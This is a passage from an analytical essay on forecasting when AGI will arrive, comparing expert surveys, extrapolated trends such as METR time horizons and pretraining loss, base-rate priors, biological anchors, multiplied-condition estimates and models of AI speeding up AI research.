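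LEAP has had problems with wording too. In an earlier wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best description in 2030. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the two are different. Suppose every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose "moderate". The average answer for "rapid" is 23%, but every expert thinks it virtually impossible that most of the panel will choose it. FRI corrected its wording after the criticism.

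The AGI question avoids that mistake because members estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The forecast can therefore be settled even though people can't agree on a test for AGI. But members have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and some colleagues may be slow to admit that AGI exists.

### Choosing between groups of experts

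Other groups give much earlier dates than the panel. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The Metaculus definition includes robotics, which should make it harder to meet than LEAP's, but it doesn't require the ability to do most office jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the people who answer AI questions on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI.

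The same difficulty comes up among superforecasters. In 2022 a group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and much more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Some of the difference must be due to ChatGPT, which came out between the two forecasts. The forecasts alone can't show whether the rest is because people who study AI closely learn that AGI is coming soon, or because people who already believe this are more likely to study AI.

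Company leaders know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have the strongest financial reasons to say that AGI is near. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility. This approach is sensible, but choosing the weights requires judgement, and Armstrong and colleagues see no evidence that people are good at choosing between experts who disagree.

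So far, forecasters' track records don't favour one timeline over another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about AI progress in 2025 as people who expected it later.

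## Extending measured trends

Forecasters who distrust opinions about AGI can start from measurements instead. They pick a quantity that researchers have measured repeatedly, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete, and calculate how fast it has grown. They decide what level would count as AGI and calculate when the quantity will reach it if the growth continues.

For a measure that grows exponentially, the date is

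*t* = *t*₀ + *D* · log₂(*H*\* / *H*₀)

where *H*₀ is the level at the starting date *t*₀, *H*\* is the level that counts as arrival, and *D* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so if each takes six months, the date is 18 months away.

### METR's time horizons

The measure people most often extend this way is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed in March 2025. They timed experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long experts take on tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. For the best models of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

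Few tasks last exactly as long as a system's horizon, so METR has to estimate it from results on shorter and longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the original model. If *p* is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

METR fits *α*, the system's general ability, and *β*, which determines how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At even odds, the log-odds of success are zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The model doesn't include release dates, so the exponential growth METR found isn't built into it.

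A two-hour horizon means that a system has, on average, about even odds of completing tasks that take people two hours. AI usually finishes such tasks much faster than people do, and its odds vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

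The formula is easiest to check against a date that has already passed. Suppose a forecast starts from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and runs 20 months, to November 2026. A doubling time of seven months, roughly the average since 2019, gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 32 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

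The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks. METR had warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even so, the long-run average would have put a 27-hour horizon in December 2027, 13 months too late.

A cautious forecaster might well have chosen that average, since it used six years of data. But the doubling time was shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest estimate by Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

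Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Horizon to reach | Roughly equal to | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | A month's work | 9 months (2027) | 18 months (2028) |
| 2,000 hours | A year's work | 22 months (2028) | 43 months (2030) |
| 20,000 hours | Ten years' work | 34 months (2029) | 67 months (2032) |
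| 80,000 hours | A whole career | 42 months (2030) | 81 months (2033) |

Using the slower doubling time instead of the faster one nearly doubles every wait. The choice of level matters less than one might expect, because making the task ten times longer adds only 3.3 doublings, or one more year at the faster rate.

Errors in the horizons themselves don't matter very much either, for the same reason. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have had more skilled people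 attempt the harder tasks, which could be more serious because it could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

It would be much harder to see that the trend was about to level off. Growth heading for a ceiling looks exponential at first. If time horizons followed the standard S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 270 hours, they would now be only about 10% below a curve with no ceiling, and nobody can measure them that precisely. METR doesn't fit S-shaped curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

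### The level that counts as AGI

Measuring time horizons can't settle which row of the table counts as AGI, because that depends on the definition of AGI, and the usual definitions don't mention task length. LEAP's, for example, requires a system to outperform very good professionals in every office job.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. It bases its human times on someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the code and the colleagues. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards.

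The level of a software trend arguably still indicates something about general ability. Someone who works on one project for a year has to plan, notice mistakes and learn things that nobody knew at the start, and a system that could do all this for software might be able to do it elsewhere. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. A field that is a hundred times behind software but growing equally fast is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the faster rate.

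That argument covers only work that someone can score. The November update also included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports some of the results, citing MIT Technology Review. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress in judgement is much slower, extending the software trend will give too early a date for AGI, and nobody has enough measurements of judgement to calculate a better one.

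Forecasters also have to choose how reliable the system must be. Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of all assignments, so METR also reports 80% horizons, which are shorter. Suppose the best system's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, or 2.7 hours. It would then reach eight hours within about six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one. Even if it were only a hundredth, it would reach eight hours in 2029 at the slower rate. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2030 for a very similar milestone, so that expert either expected the trend to slow a lot or didn't extend it.

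Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding means that a doubling can represent far more progress in some parts of the scale than in others, and nobody knows how much it will represent at 2,000 hours.

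A forecast that AI will reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 2028 may be impractical to score in the way METR has scored earlier horizons. To time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. With 2,000-hour tasks, it would need 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years.

### How fast the errors grow

Forecasters can estimate how far off a trend forecast is likely to be by testing the same method on many older technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested forecasts of the costs of 62 technologies. For each past date, they forecast the later costs using only the earlier ones, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

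They tested six proposed laws. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and both laws fit perfectly.

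Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production give different predictions when production stops growing at its usual rate. A similar question for AI is whether time horizons grow with time or with the effort that companies put in. METR's chart plots time horizons against dates, but the passage of time doesn't itself improve AI. If spending on compute stopped growing, a forecast made by extending the chart would probably be too optimistic.

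In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the errors should be. They treated technological progress as a random walk with drift, meaning that in each period the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock, *τ* is the number of periods ahead and *m* is the number of past periods used to estimate the average. The first term arises because future shocks add up. The second is there because the forecaster has only an estimate of the average, and a mistake in it does more damage the further ahead one looks. Farmer and Lafond checked the method on 53 technologies and found that a version allowing for shocks that carry over between periods described the actual errors well.

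For time horizons, the calculation might use four-month periods, with an average of one doubling per period, a typical shock of half a doubling, and data from five past periods (the 20 months since March 2025). The central forecast for two years ahead (six periods) is then 27 × 2⁶, or about 1,700 hours. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × (6 + 36/5)), or 1.8 doublings, which gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the horizon will be between 490 and 6,100 hours. In calendar time, the uncertainty is about seven months either way at two years ahead and 13 months at four.

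The shock size in this example is invented, and the resulting ranges are probably too narrow regardless, because the formula assumes a constant average growth rate and the doubling time of the horizons has roughly halved. Farmer and Lafond also studied the costs of existing products. A trend in solar panel prices can continue for decades without anyone having to decide when it has produced something new, whereas forecasting AGI from a trend requires that decision.

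### Pretraining loss

In 2026, one of the most basic measures of AI progress, pretraining loss, changed pace. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss is the usual measure of how well it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", do the same for every token in a test text, and average the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions.

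*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this measure key to understanding AI progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

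Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

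A break like this greatly changes a projected date. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

It isn't clear which pace to use. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the new pace is partly catching up and should fade. The published values are compatible with this, because the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the model at 0.76, which is roughly twice the old pace and well below seven times. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape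 of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test data.

Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Someone who extended the loss trend at the end of 2025 would have concluded that AI was barely improving. Yet the time horizon had grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5.

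Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for successful attempts at practice tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in reply to OpenAI and explained that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so the levels of their losses aren't directly comparable.

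Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not give a date for AGI, because no one has a theory that connects a loss of 0.69 with particular abilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The mathematical results at 0.76 came as a surprise even though the loss had been falling for years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

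Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes a forecast less likely to depend on one unrepresentative test. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice as fast as before.

The index shows no second break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll, although Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend in November 2026. METR researchers have suggested an explanation, which is only a hypothesis so far. Models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning before answering, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's models improved first mainly in reasoning and then mainly in prediction, the index could rise steadily while the loss fell suddenly.

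In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the estimate and adds that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

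A pseudonymous blogger proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company's progress sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

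The two explanations fit the same data points but lead to different forecasts. If AI is speeding up AI research, better AI should speed it up further, and assuming a constant growth rate would give too late a date. If both companies got a single boost from a new way of training, there is no reason to expect another one soon. Data from the next year or two would help to distinguish the explanations, but it will come too late to forecast those years.

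The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

Choosing the level that would mark AGI's arrival is even harder with the index than with time horizons. A 2,000-hour task is at least comparable to a year's work, but a score of 200 has no such equivalent because Epoch chose the scale. Forecasters can extend the trend line to 200, but they have no independent reason to call that score AGI.

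### Tests that wear out

A test can measure a trend only while AI systems get some answers right and some wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation released a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

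Nobody could have forecast this from the first scores, because they were all close to zero and showed no trend to extend. A straight line through the March and November scores would be useless for forecasting 2027 scores, because it would soon pass 100%. Near the top of a test, a large improvement in AI may raise the score only slightly, so progress can appear to stop because the test has too few hard questions left. The 30-point gap between two runs of the same model also shows that scores from different set-ups may not be comparable.

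ARC-AGI-3 stopped being useful unusually quickly, but Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often do so within two years of release. Some test questions also leak into the models' training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some tests secret, continually writing new ones, and watching for sudden changes as well as extending trends.

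Replacing a test creates a new problem, because the trend then combines results from different tests. METR's 27-hour figure, for example, comes from tasks that didn't exist when the chart began. METR compares old and new tasks by how long they take humans, and Epoch links tests through models that have taken more than one of them. Both methods are sensible, but if the new tasks happen to suit AI better or worse than the old ones did, the switch will look like a change in the pace of progress.

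### Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil

Henry Adams extended a trend much further than METR has. He observed that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, output would have grown about four-thousandfold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

Adams's forecast that human thought would reach its limit by 2025 had an even weaker basis. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided history into phases and proposed that each lasts the square root of the one before it, measured in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 400 years from 1600, the electric phase would last √400, or 20 years, and the next √20, or about four and a half, which puts the limit at about 2025.

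The calculation depends on counting in years. In months, 400 years is 4,800, whose square root is about 69, so the electric phase would last less than six years instead of 20. A rule whose predictions change with the unit of time can't describe anything real, and Adams could have found this flaw without knowing what would happen by 2025.

Modern forecasters can reach infinity in a similar way. If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. In March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data since 2019 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. That gave some reason to avoid curves of this shape, but the doubling time has shortened since then. An infinite result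 shows only that something outside the formula must eventually change, not when it will.

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is more ambitious than either calculation. As Fisher and Severini describe it, Kurzweil traces a single pattern of exponential growth from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and technology to machines that merge with people. He expects intelligence to eventually spread through the whole universe.

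One weakness is that Kurzweil chose the milestones. People know far more about recent events than about ancient ones, so a list of important events tends to become denser towards the present whether or not history is accelerating.

Armstrong and colleagues raise a different objection to Kurzweil's law, using their test of whether a pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor strikes or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Societies can also lose technology when their populations shrink or become isolated, as happened in Tasmania. Anyone who accepts the law must believe that none of this could have changed the schedule much. Armstrong and colleagues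 conclude that the law is best regarded as a literary device.

They find the trend much more convincing when it covers only modern computing. Computers kept improving exponentially as engineers moved from one kind of hardware to another, so no single invention seems to have been essential. But there is no agreement about why the trend has lasted, so it is hard to imagine what would have broken it in the past or to know what might break it in the future.

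The trend in time horizons does only moderately well on the same test. If ChatGPT had flopped in 2022, investors might have waited years before paying for enormous data centres, and AI would probably still have improved, but more slowly. If researchers had worked out how to train reasoning models in 2020, the acceleration would have come sooner. On nostalgebraist's reading, two companies took this step about a year apart, and their trends accelerated at different times. The upward direction therefore looks fairly robust, but the doubling time, which has a larger effect on the forecast date, looks much more accidental.

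A forecaster could deal with this by giving a probability to each pace. Suppose they see a 50% chance that horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 30% chance that they will return to doubling every seven months, and a 20% chance that they will level off before reaching 2,000 hours. The forecaster should then give about a 50% chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2028 and about 80% by the end of 2030. But the three probabilities come from the forecaster's own judgement, which extending a measured trend was supposed to replace.

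## Models that calculate a date

Some forecasters put their judgements into a model so that other people can see and change each judgement. These models differ greatly in how much they assume about AI. The simplest uses only the date AI research began and the fact that nobody has built AGI since.

### Seventy years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. His rule of succession follows from these assumptions. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

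To apply the rule to AGI, a forecaster can count each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed trial. After 70 failures, the chance of failing again next year is 71/72, then 72/73 the year after, and so on. Multiplying the first ten of these fractions gives 71/81, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, shows that the same rule gives implausible results for 1956: a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Even the Dartmouth proposal was less optimistic. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though it barely changes a forecast made today (12.5% instead of 12.3%). The starting date matters much more. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only in about 2000, when computers with roughly the brain's processing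 power became affordable, would count 26 years of failure and get a ten-year chance of 27%.

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of AGI in the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

| Chance in the first year | AGI within ten years, as seen in 1956 | AGI within ten years, as seen in 2026 |
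|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

To choose *N*, Davidson looks at how long comparable projects took. For example, he lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that serious scientific fields set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. He also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He settles on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

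If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, the formula lowers it only to 1 in 370 after seventy years of failure. Sceptics often argue that researchers have promised AGI for 70 years without delivering it, but someone who thinks AGI is extremely unlikely in the next decade can't base that mainly on these failures and must have some other reason to think it would take many centuries.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counts trials in researcher-years and in compute. Both have grown quickly, so the coming decade contains more trials than an average past decade. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with compute. These figures date from the end of 2020. After weighting the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he reached 8% by 2036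 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

Davidson uses trials to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might take. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Research does build on itself, unlike repeated throws of a die, but the method doesn't depend on the trials being real. Davidson found that other ways of spreading the probability gave similar results when he chose their inputs in the same way.

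A bigger limitation is that the model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson describes the result as what someone might believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how many researchers and computers were at work, and that there was still no AGI. That person would not know that computers can now write. The 8% is therefore a starting point for people who do know, and most of the disagreement about AGI is over how far to adjust it.

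### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used much more information. Her target was "transformative AI", which her colleague Holden Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Her method, known as biological anchors, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and its evolution as guides.
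2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly compute gets cheaper and how much companies will spend on it.
4. Find the year in which companies can afford enough.

Cotra used several guides because nobody knows which is right. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Others assumed an artificial network that runs on about as much compute as the brain and needs anything from seconds to years of experience before its performance can be judged. The largest was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms. She gave each guide a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that every one of them was far too low. The resulting median date was near 2050.

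The calculation works much like extending a trend. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Effective compute includes improvements in algorithms, so halving the compute an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is log(10¹²)/log(3.6), or about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold, the wait is about 12 years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds only about five years in the first case and three in the second.

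Those two growth rates are roughly what Cotra expected and what happened, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. The review draws on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. She didn't account for companies tending to train each model for longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year.

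Cotra had taken that number mainly from a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered it, because it seemed easier to improve on a narrow test than on the broad abilities of transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, though even the original figure would have been far too low. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

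In 2023 Davidson published a version that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 by 2022. Her original model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that this was partly because the model used single values for important inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range of values would have given early dates more weight.

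Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. For example, someone in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by using more of what they had, but someone in 1920 could build one easily, and "algorithmic progress" describes that difference poorly. The method's history gave him some support. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing power in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. But in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s, which looks much better today.

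Alexander thinks the change of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened, since companies have progressed mostly by using larger versions of known techniques and steadily improving their algorithms. However, Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably come before 2050, because people would look for better methods if the existing ones were going to take that long. Alexander thinks that part was right. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, as he co-wrote a forecast of the same general kind in 2025.

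Karnofsky defends the model more modestly in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the model useful for setting limits on the date. If brute force would probably be enough by the 2050s, a cleverer method can only bring the date forward. On this reading, the new methods Yudkowsky describes are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the model's date, but they don't refute the model.

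This is a reasonable defence, and the bound has held up better than the median. But the bound is soft, because compute might not be enough if some necessary idea is missing. The defence also gives up most of what people wanted from the model, because a government that learns only that AGI will probably come before 2055 can't tell whether it has three years to prepare or thirty.

### Chains of conditions

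Some models lead to very low probabilities by listing everything that has to go right. In 2023 Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met:

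| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
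| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. None of them looks absurd on its own, and listing them makes it easy for readers to see where they disagree. But being slightly too pessimistic about every condition makes the product far too low. Ten conditions at 58% each give the same 0.4%, while ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%. Few people can say confidently whether a condition like "war doesn't derail progress" should be given 70% or 90%.

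Some of the conditions also depend on how AGI is defined. If it only has to do intellectual work, robots aren't needed, and perhaps the enormous growth in chips and electricity isn't either. Removing both conditions raises the estimate to 1.4%, which is still very low.

Critics make two more serious objections to chains of this kind. The first is that they leave out other routes to the same result. For example, AGI that learns no faster than a person could still be transformative if a company trained it once and ran a million copies. If there are three independent ways to meet a condition and each has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 78%. The second objection is that a war or a recession may delay AGI by a few years without preventing it by 2043.

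The other objection is that the conditions are connected. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easier than people thought and each of ten conditions has a 90% chance. In the other, AI is harder and each has a 26% chance. Any single condition then has a 58% chance overall. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, but the true chance that all ten hold is 17%, because if one holds, the others are more likely to. A forecaster who allowed for this would raise the estimate for each condition given that the earlier ones held, to 76% for the second and nearly 90% by the sixth.

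Sanders and Allyn-Feuer correctly made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, but it is doubtful whether anyone can do this well in practice. To estimate the third probability, they had to imagine a world where AGI already learns faster than people and might be redesigning chips and its own software. They still put the chance of making it cheap to run at only 16%.

Nate Silver made a similar calculation in August 2015, dividing Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. One such failure proves little, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that make him more likely to survive the fourth.

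Treating AGI as a series of steps doesn't by itself produce low probabilities. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities than his simpler model for the first decades, but later the two agreed to within a factor of two. His models didn't assume how many steps were left, so they left open the possibility that researchers had already completed all but one. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer assumed that all ten of their conditions were still in doubt in 2023, and nearly all of their pessimism comes from that assumption and the probabilities they assigned to the conditions.

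### When AI speeds up AI research

In the models so far, apart from Davidson's 2023 version, people do the research. If AI does part of it, each improvement helps to produce the next one, and the date can move forward a long way. Suppose AGI needs five more years of research at the old pace:

| Speed-up from AI | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.2 times | 4.2 years |
| Stays at 1.7 times | 2.9 years |
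| Starts at 1.2 times and doubles every year | 2.0 years |
| Starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year | 1.6 years |

In this example, whether the speed-up grows matters more than how large it is today, but its growth is even harder to measure than its size.

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company that automates its programming, then its research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. The team later explained that 2027 had been the most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast that leaves some probability for the 2040s and beyond has a median later than its most likely year. In AXRP's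 *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the story had roughly followed Kokotajlo's median at the time they began writing.

The model behind the scenario extended METR's time horizons to a level at which AI could replace a company's programmers, then allowed for AI speeding up the work. Its median dates for that milestone were 2027 to 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

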